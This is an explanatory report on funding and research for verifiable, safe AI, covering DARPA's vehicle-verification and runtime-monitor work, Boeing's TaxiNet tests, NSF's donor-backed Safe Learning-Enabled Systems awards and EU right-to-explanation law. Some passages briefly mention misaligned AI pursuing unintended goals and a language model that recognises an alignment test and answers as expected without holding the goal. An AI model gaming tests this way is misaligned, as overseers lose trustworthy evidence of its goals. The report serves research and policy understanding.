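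The software started with a small set of possible states and calculated every state the vehicle could reach one step later. It drew a box around those states, used the box as the next starting point, and repeated the process. The boxes keep the number of cases from growing too large, but they include some states the vehicle can't reach, as the quick method did in the small example.

In three of four scenarios, the vehicle cleared the obstacle, in one case after 30 seconds. In the fourth, it started within 17 meters of the obstacle and was heading toward it. The box overlapped the forbidden area after 11 seconds, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the vehicle was in danger or the box was too big.

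The three successful proofs cover a very narrow range of cases, since each allowed the starting values to vary by only 0.0001 in either direction. The simple model's position also differed from the simulator's by an average of about 0.6 meters, nearly a third of the safety distance. A proof about the model therefore may not hold for the simulator, and is even less certain to hold for a vehicle in the sea.

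### Proofs for images and sonar

A network that processes images has far more inputs. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues reported in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that Vanderbilt's team verified VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in 574 seconds on a single processor core. This met the project's goal of verifying networks of this kind in less than an hour, which is stated in Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*.

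But the proof covered only a very narrow set of pictures:

altered picture = original picture + a × noise, with a ≤ 0.00000002

The noise pattern was fixed, so only its strength, a, could vary, and only slightly. The attackers in GARD could change every pixel independently, so a proof against them would have to cover a vastly larger set of pictures. Given the time limit, the team had no reason to attempt one.

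For the underwater vehicle, Johnson's group had to verify a network that labels every pixel in a sonar image, for example as pipe or background. The images measured 100 by 512 pixels, so a complete proof has to cover 51,200 labels instead of one. *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability* introduced a way to do this. In a public example using a 28-by-56-pixel image of handwritten digits, in which the attacker could darken four pixels, the analysis took about 20 seconds.

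Johnson also reported a result on real sonar data. The group trained a network mostly on synthetic images and proved that no disturbance up to a certain size could fool it on any image in the test set. Johnson didn't give the size, saying "I have to be a little vague here," so nobody outside the project can tell whether the proof would cover ordinary sonar noise.

Students at Penn tried dividing the image into small patches. In *Verifiably Robust Sonar Perception*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2021) used a network to classify whether each patch showed part of a pipeline, then calculated the vehicle's distance from the pipeline with ordinary geometry. A verifier checked each patch separately. If it couldn't determine whether a disturbance could change a patch's label, the researchers assumed the label could change, and calculated the distance for every resulting combination of labels. With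 the limit on pixel changes set to 100, the average error was 17.9%. The true distance averaged about 26 meters, so the estimate might be off by 4 or 5 meters. That is imprecise, but an engineer can allow for a known error when deciding how far to keep the vehicle from the pipeline. The images came from a simulator, with artificial noise.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these proofs concern inputs close to ones the researchers already had. In operation, the vehicle must also detect when its sensor data is quite different from those inputs. In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, Karsai explained how Vanderbilt's detector does this.

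The researchers set aside some of the training data and give each example a strangeness score. The score can be the error of a second network trained to compress and rebuild pictures, since it rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. For a new picture, the software calculates p, the share of the set-aside examples that are at least as strange. If 10 of 1,000 are, p is 0.01.

One strange picture may be an accident, so the detector combines several:

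M = (ε · p₁^(ε−1)) × (ε · p₂^(ε−1)) × …

The full method averages M over every ε from 0 to 1, but ε = 0.5 shows how it works. A strange picture with p = 0.01 multiplies M by 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Starting from 1, M therefore rises to 3,125 after five such strange pictures in a row, or falls to about 0.18 after five such ordinary ones. The detector sounds an alarm when M stays high.

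The team tested the detector on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car approached an obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h and had to stop 1 to 3 meters away. The researchers had trained its camera network on 8,160 images with rain levels from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. When they made the rain heavier, the detector flagged the change quickly, with few false alarms.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which describes this work, notes that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause a large error. If a car braked for every unfamiliar input, such as an unusual cloud, it would be safe but useless. The paper leaves tests on real-world data to future work.

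### Monitoring the vehicle's movements

Karsai and colleagues also describe a monitor that uses the network's latest steering command to calculate where the vehicle could go in the next moment. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle, a simpler and slower controller takes over. The monitor needs an accurate model of the vehicle's motion, but it doesn't analyze the network, so the network's size doesn't matter.

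The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. The network drove it at 1 meter per second using camera images, and the backup controller drove it at 0.7. In the demonstration, the car had collisions only when it ran without the monitor. In 20 runs with each of two controllers, the monitor added an average of about 7 to 20 milliseconds of computing time.

The approach depends on accurate information about where obstacles are. If the car's other sensors also miss a pedestrian, the monitor will classify a path that hits the pedestrian as safe.

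### An aircraft that taxis itself

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system uses a wing camera to estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. Conventional code then steers the aircraft, which Boeing required to stay within 1.5 meters of the center line.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator with VerifAI, a tool that searches for conditions in which a system fails. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. Since the aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the center line, they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters of it.

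In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. It performed poorly in the early morning and at an intersection where another runway hid the markings. It also performed poorly on clear afternoons, even though the pictures were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture in the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the problem went away.

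The researchers reran the failed tests with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network had caused all the failures. Retraining it on a more even spread of conditions raised the success rate to 83% and cut departures from the runway to 0.6%, though it still couldn't handle the intersection.

Fremont and colleagues found these problems by testing. A proof about tiny pixel changes would not have revealed them, because a shadow greatly changes a large part of the picture. To rule out this kind of failure, engineers would need a mathematical description of every shadow the camera might see.

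Other researchers made the taxiing problem easier to verify. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a taxiing network kept small, with 8-by-16-pixel input images and 32 ReLUs, partly so that a verifier can check it faster. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead lets the network's estimates take any value, then derives the conditions they must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. This analysis doesn't verify the network, so someone still has to check that it meets those conditions.

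The Collins team added monitors to the network. One used GPS, one found the center line with conventional image processing, and one calculated the aircraft's position from its acceleration. Software used the estimate with the least uncertainty and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. To test this, the team trained a network on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. in the simulator. The monitors intervened before the aircraft left the safe area.

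Cofer asked whether engineers can always make the monitors and the backup simpler than the network. On a taxiway they can, because GPS measures the aircraft's position directly. But a camera network is most valuable when GPS isn't available, and without GPS the system loses its best monitor. For a task such as recognizing a pedestrian, there may be no simple alternative.

DARPA reported in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) that a small test aircraft in the program had steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera. HRL Laboratories combined computer-checked proofs with a monitor on an Army ground vehicle, which navigated around obstacles. Northrop's underwater vehicle completed its inspection using much less time and energy. These demonstrations show that the tools can run on real vehicles, but DARPA didn't say how many trials there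 were or how often the vehicles failed.

### How the results compare with the targets

The underwater vehicle proof had 8 dimensions, fewer than half of the 20 that Neema suggested for Phase 1. It included three networks, more than the suggested one or two, but two of them were stand-ins the researchers had created for the proof. VGG16 is much larger than any network Neema could have expected a team to verify in 2017, but only one number could vary in the VGG16 proof.

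It's unclear whether the monitors met the 10% target, because the unfamiliar-input detector takes about as long to run as the network it monitors, and that time could be a large or small share of a vehicle's total computing. If the model car's controller made 20 decisions a second, the monitor's 7 to 20 milliseconds would take up 14% to 40% of the time available for each decision.

DARPA's account of Phase 1 gives no figures for any of the four measures. Of these, the reduction in physical trials matters most, because the program began from the premise that testing everything is impossible. To measure that reduction, evaluators would have to decide how many trials a proof can replace. A proof about a simplified model might replace very few, because evaluators would still have to test whether the model matches the vehicle.

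Neema said after Phase 1 that the technologies still needed important work before real-world use. The program's most visible legacy is its software. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists more than 20 public tools for verification, monitoring and assurance cases, including NNV and VerifAI. Johnson reported that the group's work had also reached Toyota and the verification library that MathWorks sells for its Matlab software. He also helped lead a 2022 workshop that contributed to a similarly worded NSF call.

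### ANSR, AI Quantified and what researchers can verify now

DARPA's next program in this area, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), began in 2022. It combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules. For example, a network might identify vehicles in a drone's video, while written rules determine which areas the drone may enter. Engineers can check the rules much more easily than the network. However, if the network misclassifies a bus as a tank, applying the rules correctly may still lead to a wrong conclusion.

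Johnson's summary of the 2022 workshop suggested that statistical learning probably wouldn't be enough and that the field would need combinations like this. Systems that rely mainly on learning have since become far more capable. That weakens the case for using symbolic reasoning to improve performance, but not the case for using it to make systems easier to verify.

By 2025, some of the researchers who had worked on exact proofs were using probabilistic methods for the hardest networks. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) explains that for networks that label every pixel, traditional methods either can't handle the size or give bounds too loose to be useful. Hashemi, Sasaki, Johnson and colleagues describe similar work in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. They calculate a region that contains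 the network's output with at least a chosen probability, then check whether a pixel keeps the same label throughout that region.

A probabilistic guarantee may be good enough for random sensor noise. If 99.9% of disturbances leave a label unchanged, a vehicle that averages several images will rarely go wrong. But the guarantee offers little protection against attackers like those studied in GARD, who would search for the other 0.1%.

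Exact proofs are therefore most practical for small controllers, or for larger networks when only a little can change in the input. Companies are still interested in them. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), including Boeing researchers, used verification to study when an aircraft's networks can safely estimate its position and orientation during landing.

Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement of what to prove. "Stay 2 meters from the obstacle" is easy to write as a formula, but "notice every pedestrian" is harder, and the desired behavior of a language model is harder still.

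In 2024, DARPA announced AI Quantified, which is meant to provide a different kind of guarantee by developing mathematics that predicts when an AI system will have a particular capability and how well it will perform. Such a theory could help a buyer decide whether a model suits a class of tasks without proving anything about individual answers. That may not be enough for a vehicle, because a system with excellent average performance can still fail at a particular intersection.

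## National science agency calls on safe and trustworthy AI

In February 2023, NSF invited universities to propose research on how to make systems with machine-learned components safe. The subject was close to that of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, but NSF had two unusual partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, advises wealthy donors on where to give. Most of its grant money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

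Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program and listed it under potential risks from advanced AI. People who work on those risks worry that a very capable system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by pursuing goals its developers never intended. Many NSF applicants already studied safety, but mostly the safety of robots, vehicles and other machines. The program is a good test of whether a donor can interest a science agency's researchers in this other kind of risk.

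### What applicants had to promise

In its 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF argued that a good score on a fixed test set gives little assurance about unseen conditions. The agency thought it might be impossible to prove a system safe for every possible input, so applicants could instead offer evidence from systematic tests under realistic but pessimistic conditions.

Each proposal needed four labeled sections, and NSF returned proposals without review if any were missing. Suppose a team proposed a robot that carries medicine around a hospital. Under "Components," the team would describe the robot's learned parts, such as a camera network that finds people, and explain why the robot needs them. Under "Rationale," it would define safety for the whole robot in plain language, perhaps as hitting someone less than once in a million trips. Under "Safety Plan," it would give the conditions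 this claim depends on, such as a maximum walking speed, and describe tools for checking how well the robot meets it. Under "Validation," it would plan simulations and trials.

A team studying a chatbot would find the rationale much harder to write. The team could promise that the chatbot never prints a credit card number, but there is no agreed test for whether it ever misleads the user.

NSF offered Foundation awards of up to $800,000 over three years and Synergy awards of up to $1.5 million over four. It expected to fund up to five Foundation and four Synergy projects in each of two rounds, which at the maximum amounts would use the entire planned budget of $10 million a round. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual system, which robotics laboratories usually already have.

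Some of the call fits the donors' concerns well. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which is close to a definition of misalignment. It suggested that researchers might need to inspect a model's internal logic to find behavior that ordinary tests miss. It also excluded work that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy, which matters to people who fear advanced AI because they don't want safety grants to fund more capable models.

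Applicants could meet every requirement without addressing misalignment, for example by proving that a drone stays inside a fenced area. NSF excluded security against adversaries, which was the main subject of GARD and TrojAI.

### Who chose the projects

NSF ran the review and made the decisions. The donors could observe and had access to the proposals and anonymized reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The donors would later receive information from the projects' annual and final reports. Their best opportunity to influence the research was therefore before NSF published the call.

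NSF usually has three to ten outside specialists in a proposal's field review it. For this program, reviewers applied the agency's normal criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and also judged the four required sections. The criteria gave no preference to proposals on risks from advanced AI. A specialist in control theory can tell whether a proof about a drone is correct and original, and has no particular reason to mark it down because it won't help with a deceptive language model.

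Researchers could join only one proposal per deadline and lead no more than two awards over the whole program. These limits spread the money among more groups, whereas a DARPA manager can give several million dollars to one team.

### The awards

In late 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more money and two more projects than it had planned. One of them, Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, has a listed award of $750,000 starting October 1, 2023. That December, Mallon wrote about two awards to the University of Pennsylvania in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (2023).

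Proposals for the second round were due in January 2024. The largest award whose amount is public is $1,499,417, for the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, on robots that help older people stay in their homes. Adams (2024) reported another award, of $800,000, in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled machines, lists two awards that began in October 2024.

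The investigators met at Penn in February 2025. The agenda, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, includes talks on nine projects that do not match any in NSF's first announcement. NSF had planned nine awards for the second round, so these projects are probably all or nearly all of that round's awards. If NSF spent the planned total of $20 million, about $9.1 million went to the second round.

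Sorting the 20 projects by their abstracts, slides and titles gives this picture:

| Main subject | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Control, robots, vehicles and reinforcement learning | 8 | 4 |
| Generative AI and other large models | 2 | 1 |
| Matching an AI system's goals or norms to people's | 0 | 2 |
| Other machine learning | 1 | 2 |

Twelve of the 20 projects are about controlling machines or learning to act safely, and five are about large models or misaligned goals. Some projects could fit more than one category. Both projects on misaligned goals use robots or self-driving cars as examples, and NSF's summary of one text-generation project mentions alignment with human values.

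### Research on safer machines

Several projects dealt with reinforcement learning, the method behind Oregon State's game-playing agent. Such agents normally learn only the average future reward of each action. The project at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State used distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible rewards. Suppose one action always earns 9 points, while another earns 20 points nine times in ten and loses 80 points the tenth time. The risky action has the better average:

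0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−80) = 10

An ordinary agent therefore chooses it. An agent that also knows about the one-in-ten disaster can follow a rule that forbids it.

Another method gives a robot a safety margin with a known probability of being large enough. The word "conformal" in the title of one of the Penn projects refers to this method, conformal prediction. Say a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Researchers measure the error of n earlier predictions, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the kth as the margin:

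k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable chance that the margin is too small. With 99 earlier predictions and α at 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 meters, the robot stays at least 0.4 meters from the predicted position. If the new prediction is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95.

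The guarantee can be applied without knowing how the prediction network works, which makes it attractive for large networks. However, it depends on the new situation resembling the old ones. If a robot behaves differently, pedestrians may too, and past errors will then be poor predictors of new ones. In *Science of Safe AI*, a report on the Penn meeting, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) warned that probabilistic guarantees in general depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

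Illinois and South Carolina worked on "guaranteed tubes," regions around a planned path that the vehicle provably stays inside. If a car can't stray more than 30 centimeters from its path, and the path stays 50 centimeters away from every obstacle, the car won't hit anything. Tucker describes the aim as a safe learning architecture for autonomous systems. The project also built on Simplex, a design with a simple backup controller like the one on Vanderbilt's model car.

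Other teams concentrated on testing. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve it to prevent the same failures. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* is about avoiding hazards such as collisions with cyclists. The abstract of an award that credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy describes tests on F1Tenth cars, which are one-tenth the size of real cars. NSF lists July 2027 as the award's end date.

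In *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), of Cornell and Georgia Tech, also planned to test their methods on small robotic cars, in a scaled-down city. The project combines controllers that use equations of motion with others that learn directly from experience. In the abstract, available on CPS-VO, the researchers repeat the call's sentence about fixed test sets almost word for word, then propose tools from control theory and formal methods. They may well have wanted to do exactly what NSF asked, but a funder who judged the program by the language of its abstracts would overestimate how much the research had changed.

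### Research on large models and goals

The two first-round projects on generative AI were at Harvard and at UCLA with Illinois. Harvard's team planned to develop mathematical guarantees that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behavior. One member, Hanlin Zhang, spoke at the Penn meeting about the impossibility of strong watermarking. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text or images as AI-generated. The result concerns an adversary trying to remove the watermark, so NSF seems to have applied its exclusion loosely.

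A second-round speaker, Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, described how to combine the skills of several models. Researchers start with one general model and train copies of it on different tasks. Subtracting the original weights from a copy's weights gives a "task vector," and adding a weighted average of these vectors to the original gives a merged model:

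τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

θ = θ₀ + Σ αᵢτᵢ

The original weights are θ₀, the weights of copy i are θᵢ, and the shares αᵢ add up to 1. If one weight was 2.0 in the original, 2.6 after training on medicine, and 1.8 after training on law, its entries in the two task vectors are +0.6 and −0.2. With equal shares, the merged weight is 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.2. If only a few weights matter for a task, researchers can find and change those without disturbing the rest. This could help them correct dangerous behavior, but it is equally useful for improving a model's performance in medicine and law.

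*High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) addressed the funders' main concern most directly. The project studies robots that learn what people want from feedback that may be ambiguous or irrational. It aims to limit how badly a robot could perform if it misunderstands them, and to develop "unit tests" for alignment, similar to the small checks programmers run on pieces of software.

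A simple case shows how such a test could work. Suppose a delivery robot values each minute saved at a and each unit of risk at b. The tester offers a shortcut that saves 10 minutes and adds one unit of risk. The robot refuses if:

10a + b < 0

A designer who sets a = 1 and b = −50 would want the robot to refuse, because the total is −40. A robot that had learned b = −5 would accept, because its total is +5, and the tester would know that it gives too little weight to risk. A few well-chosen questions can rule out most of the wrong values. This works because the robot's goals have a known, simple form and determine its answers. A language model may have no such formula, and if it recognizes the test, it could give the expected answer without having the goal.

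Brown gives the amount of the Utah award as $439,425 for 2024 to 2027, less than half the average first-round award.

*No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) studies mismatches between an agent's social and ethical norms and those its designers expect. Its example is a self-driving car that was meant to avoid traffic cones but swerves dangerously to do so. The project is meant to refine the agent's instructions as such surprises come up.

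The remaining projects are closer to standard work on reliability. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a driving model that labels an unfamiliar object as a billboard with 95% confidence and concludes that the car can drive on. They also studied models that answer questions about images. At Illinois, Tong and He (2025) worked on graph neural networks in *NetSafe*. These networks learn from connected data, such as payments between bank accounts. Tong and He defined safety as keeping performance up when the data changes or something disturbs it, which most researchers would call robustness. The last project in this group, at Ohio State, is on the long-term safety of people and AI systems that influence each other.

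### What the donors got for their money

Most of the program continued work the field was already doing. By June 2021, about 20 months before the 2023 call, NSF was funding a project with nearly the same name, *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* (Sznaier, 2021), with no sign that the donors were involved. Its abstract on CPS-VO proposes machines that adapt to new situations and that researchers can verify are safe, which would have fit the call well.

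Before the donors joined, NSF had also held a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI, in September 2022, which Johnson helped to lead. According to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop*, Pavithra Prabhakar was the official who presented its goals. She later became one of the four program officers for the donor-backed call. The donors therefore joined a community that already had researchers, methods and a supporter inside the agency.

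Alur and colleagues acknowledged that most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or research on computer-controlled machines. They used the 2025 meeting partly to correct this by inviting specialists in language models and machine learning theory. The participants recommended research on interpretability, groups of AI agents, and attackers who tamper with the data used to train agents or robots. These subjects are much closer to the donors' concerns, and attacks were out of scope in the original call. But NSF had made both rounds of awards before the meeting.

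In the program's favor, about a quarter of the projects dealt with large models or misaligned goals, roughly matching Open Philanthropy's share of the planned budget ($5 million). The first deadline was only six months after the release of ChatGPT, when few academics had much experience with such models. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs or giving reliable margins of error may also prove useful for advanced systems.

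Still, some of the research closest to alignment would probably have continued without the program. Brown's slides cite a 2021 paper on verifying alignment, so the idea is older than the program. NSF also funds such work without these donors, including *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* (a $599,969 award outside the program) and a workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI.

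### Other programs on trustworthy AI

NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million to Fairness in AI, a program NSF announced in 2019. The funded researchers studied systems that work less well for some groups of people, such as speech recognition that makes more mistakes with certain accents. Amazon, like Open Philanthropy later, had no vote on the proposals. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler warned in *Nature* that the company could still promote the projects that suited it. This objection applies less to Open Philanthropy, which had no product to defend, though it also had a view about which problems mattered.

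In 2023, NSF and NIST put $20 million into the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, led by the University of Maryland. Its researchers study how the public can help design AI systems and what makes people trust those systems. NSF's next call for institutes included a theme called "Strengthening AI", with awards planned for 2025.

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program, which ran from 2020 to 2024 with £33 million of public money, covered many of the same topics as NSF's awards on robots and vehicles. It had research groups on verification, resilience and security. It also funded lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to work on responsibility and regulation, treating accountability for harm as part of trustworthiness.

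Unlike these programs, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is mainly about AI systems with the wrong goals. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, and the total had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute published a list of specific open problems, such as how to stop a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. The philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences likewise requires applicants to its call, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, to help people understand, predict and control risks from frontier AI.

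A robotics group could answer NSF's call without changing its research direction. That would be much harder with the Alignment Project or the Schmidt Sciences call, because both funders named the problem they wanted solved. The drawback of naming the problem is that researchers have less freedom to show that the funder chose a poor one.

### NSF's cuts and new priorities

NSF planned only two rounds of its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program and has since marked it as archived, so the program's end is not evidence of a cut. Many of its projects run into 2027.

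The cuts of 2025 reached the universities involved. In April, NSF began terminating grants that no longer matched its priorities, eventually more than 1,000 of them. Research on diversity and misinformation was hit hardest. At the Penn meeting two months earlier, Kai Shu of Emory University had presented a poster on misinformation from language models, a subject that NSF was reluctant to support by April. Fairness research was also more vulnerable to cuts than proofs about drones, because it often compares how systems treat different racial groups.

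NSF ended nearly 200 grants to Harvard in May 2025 and suspended about 300 at UCLA in July, during the administration's disputes with both universities. These universities led the program's only two first-round projects on generative AI. Courts ordered the money restored in both cases, so any interruption to the two projects was probably temporary, though several months without a salary would still be hard on graduate students paid from the grants.

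The White House also asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion in January 2026.

NSF continued to award new grants for AI safety during this period. In September 2025, Michigan State University's *Research Roundup* (2025) announced an NSF grant of $268,000 for Sijia Liu's work on making language models safer and more reliable. A separate project is building an open framework for evaluating the dangers of language model misuse. NSF also still funds verification. A $600,000 award to the University of Colorado Boulder started in June 2026, and NSF lists it under its long-running program on computer-controlled machines. NSF also joined DARPA in AI Forge, which includes research on interpretability and control.

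In September 2026, an executive order directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence," and NSF renamed its page on AI *Super Intelligence*. According to the page, the agency spends over $700 million a year in this area. The program with Open Philanthropy, planned at $10 million a year, would have been less than 1.5% of that.

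## European regulation as a source of research calls on explainability

In the European Union, much of the demand for explainable AI has come from lawmakers. If a bank has to explain why it refused someone a loan, somebody must first work out how to explain the decisions of the bank's model. The European Commission is well placed to pay for that work because it proposes EU laws and writes the calls for most EU-funded collaborative research.

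### The dispute over a right to explanation

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when a person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved."

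These articles don't mention an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71, a paragraph in the preamble, lists such an explanation among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but recitals aren't binding by themselves.

In June 2016, two months before DARPA posted its call for Explainable AI, Goodman and Flaxman told computer scientists in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the EU law would effectively create such a right. They pointed to fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue and presented the law as an opportunity for researchers. They thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could ask whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant.

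They also simulated a kind of unfairness that is hard to notice. Every applicant had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. A cautious algorithm lent only when it was confident that the chance was above 90%. When non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the 500 people in the data, the algorithm had too few examples to be confident about them and refused them all.

Some lawyers and ethicists thought the right did not exist. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argued that Goodman and Flaxman had confused a nonbinding recital with the law's binding articles. An earlier draft of the law had included a right to explanation, and legislators seemed to have dropped it on purpose. That left only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. A credit agency would have to tell people what types of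 data it uses, but not why a particular person got a low score. Even if the stronger right existed, it would cover only decisions made without a human, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each one.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, interpret the same articles the opposite way. They argue that "meaningful information about the logic involved" is an explanation, whatever it is called, and must be good enough for people to use their other rights. For example, nobody can contest a credit score effectively without knowing what produced it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, consider the dispute partly irrelevant and suggest moving from a right to an explanation toward a "right to better decisions."

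The EU's highest court, the CJEU, largely settled the matter nine years after Goodman and Flaxman's paper. In Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting." Its information also suggested that she was creditworthy, the opposite of the result the phone company had used.

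In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The court used recital 71 to interpret the article, much as Selbst and Powles would have wanted. An expert in the case had called for the agency to hand over its mathematical formula, but the court thought a complex formula would not be enough because most people couldn't understand it. It suggested the agency could instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

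The court's rulings weakened two earlier objections. In 2023, the court had ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The agency therefore couldn't avoid its duties by leaving the final refusal to the phone company. On trade secrets, the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

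### Counterfactual explanations

The explanation the judges suggested closely resembles the method proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which is to tell people the smallest change to their data that would have altered the decision. In the paper's example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

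Two of these researchers had argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, so they wanted a kind of explanation that companies might provide voluntarily. A counterfactual explanation protects trade secrets because it reveals little about the model, and applicants don't need to understand machine learning to use it. It can help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

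To find the change, software solves this problem:

minimize over x′: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model's score, y′ is the score needed for approval, and d measures the size of the change. The software raises λ step by step until the new score is close enough to the target. The researchers suggested this measure of size:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

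Each k is one item of data, such as income. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the middle value. Dividing by it makes changes in income and debt comparable.

Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the applicant's debts, in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 29. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £8,000 scores 14. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debts, the software can compare several ways of reaching 29:

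| Change | Calculation | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 15/10 | 1.5 |
| Debts fall to £500 | 7.5/3 | 2.5 |
| Income rises to £37,500 and debts fall to £4,250 | 7.5/10 + 3.75/3 | 2.0 |

The smallest change is to income alone. This measure tends to favor changing only a few items, which makes the explanation easier to follow. But if the MAD for debts were £6,000, paying off debts would be a change of only 1.25, and the applicant would be advised to do that instead, even though the model was the same. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something they can't change.

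Their test on law students shows both the value and the limits of the method. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for the smallest changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With a crude measure of the size of a change, the results included a race of 0.3 and a grade average of 8.4. The researchers fixed this by scaling each variable and allowing only the two values for race in the data. For the Black students in their examples, the changes then included being white, which is strong evidence that the network used race.

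However, a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that a model ignores race. A lender could give every applicant a true explanation about income and still discriminate. The researchers thought large-scale statistics were a better way to find bias than explanations of single decisions.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" notes that the calculation used to find a counterfactual explanation is nearly the same as the one used to create adversarial examples, the subject of DARPA's GARD program. But an attacker spreads tiny changes over thousands of pixels, while a lender needs one or two changes that the applicant can understand. For images, the search may also produce a picture that could never occur naturally, so the paper does not treat the method as reliable for images yet.

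The UK's engineering research council supported the paper through the Alan Turing Institute. A European law had therefore prompted research without any EU research call on the subject.

### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The European Commission asked 52 experts to define trustworthy AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, listed seven requirements, including transparency, human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety. Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives. The guidelines were voluntary, but in April 2021 the Commission proposed making many of them legal duties in the AI Act.

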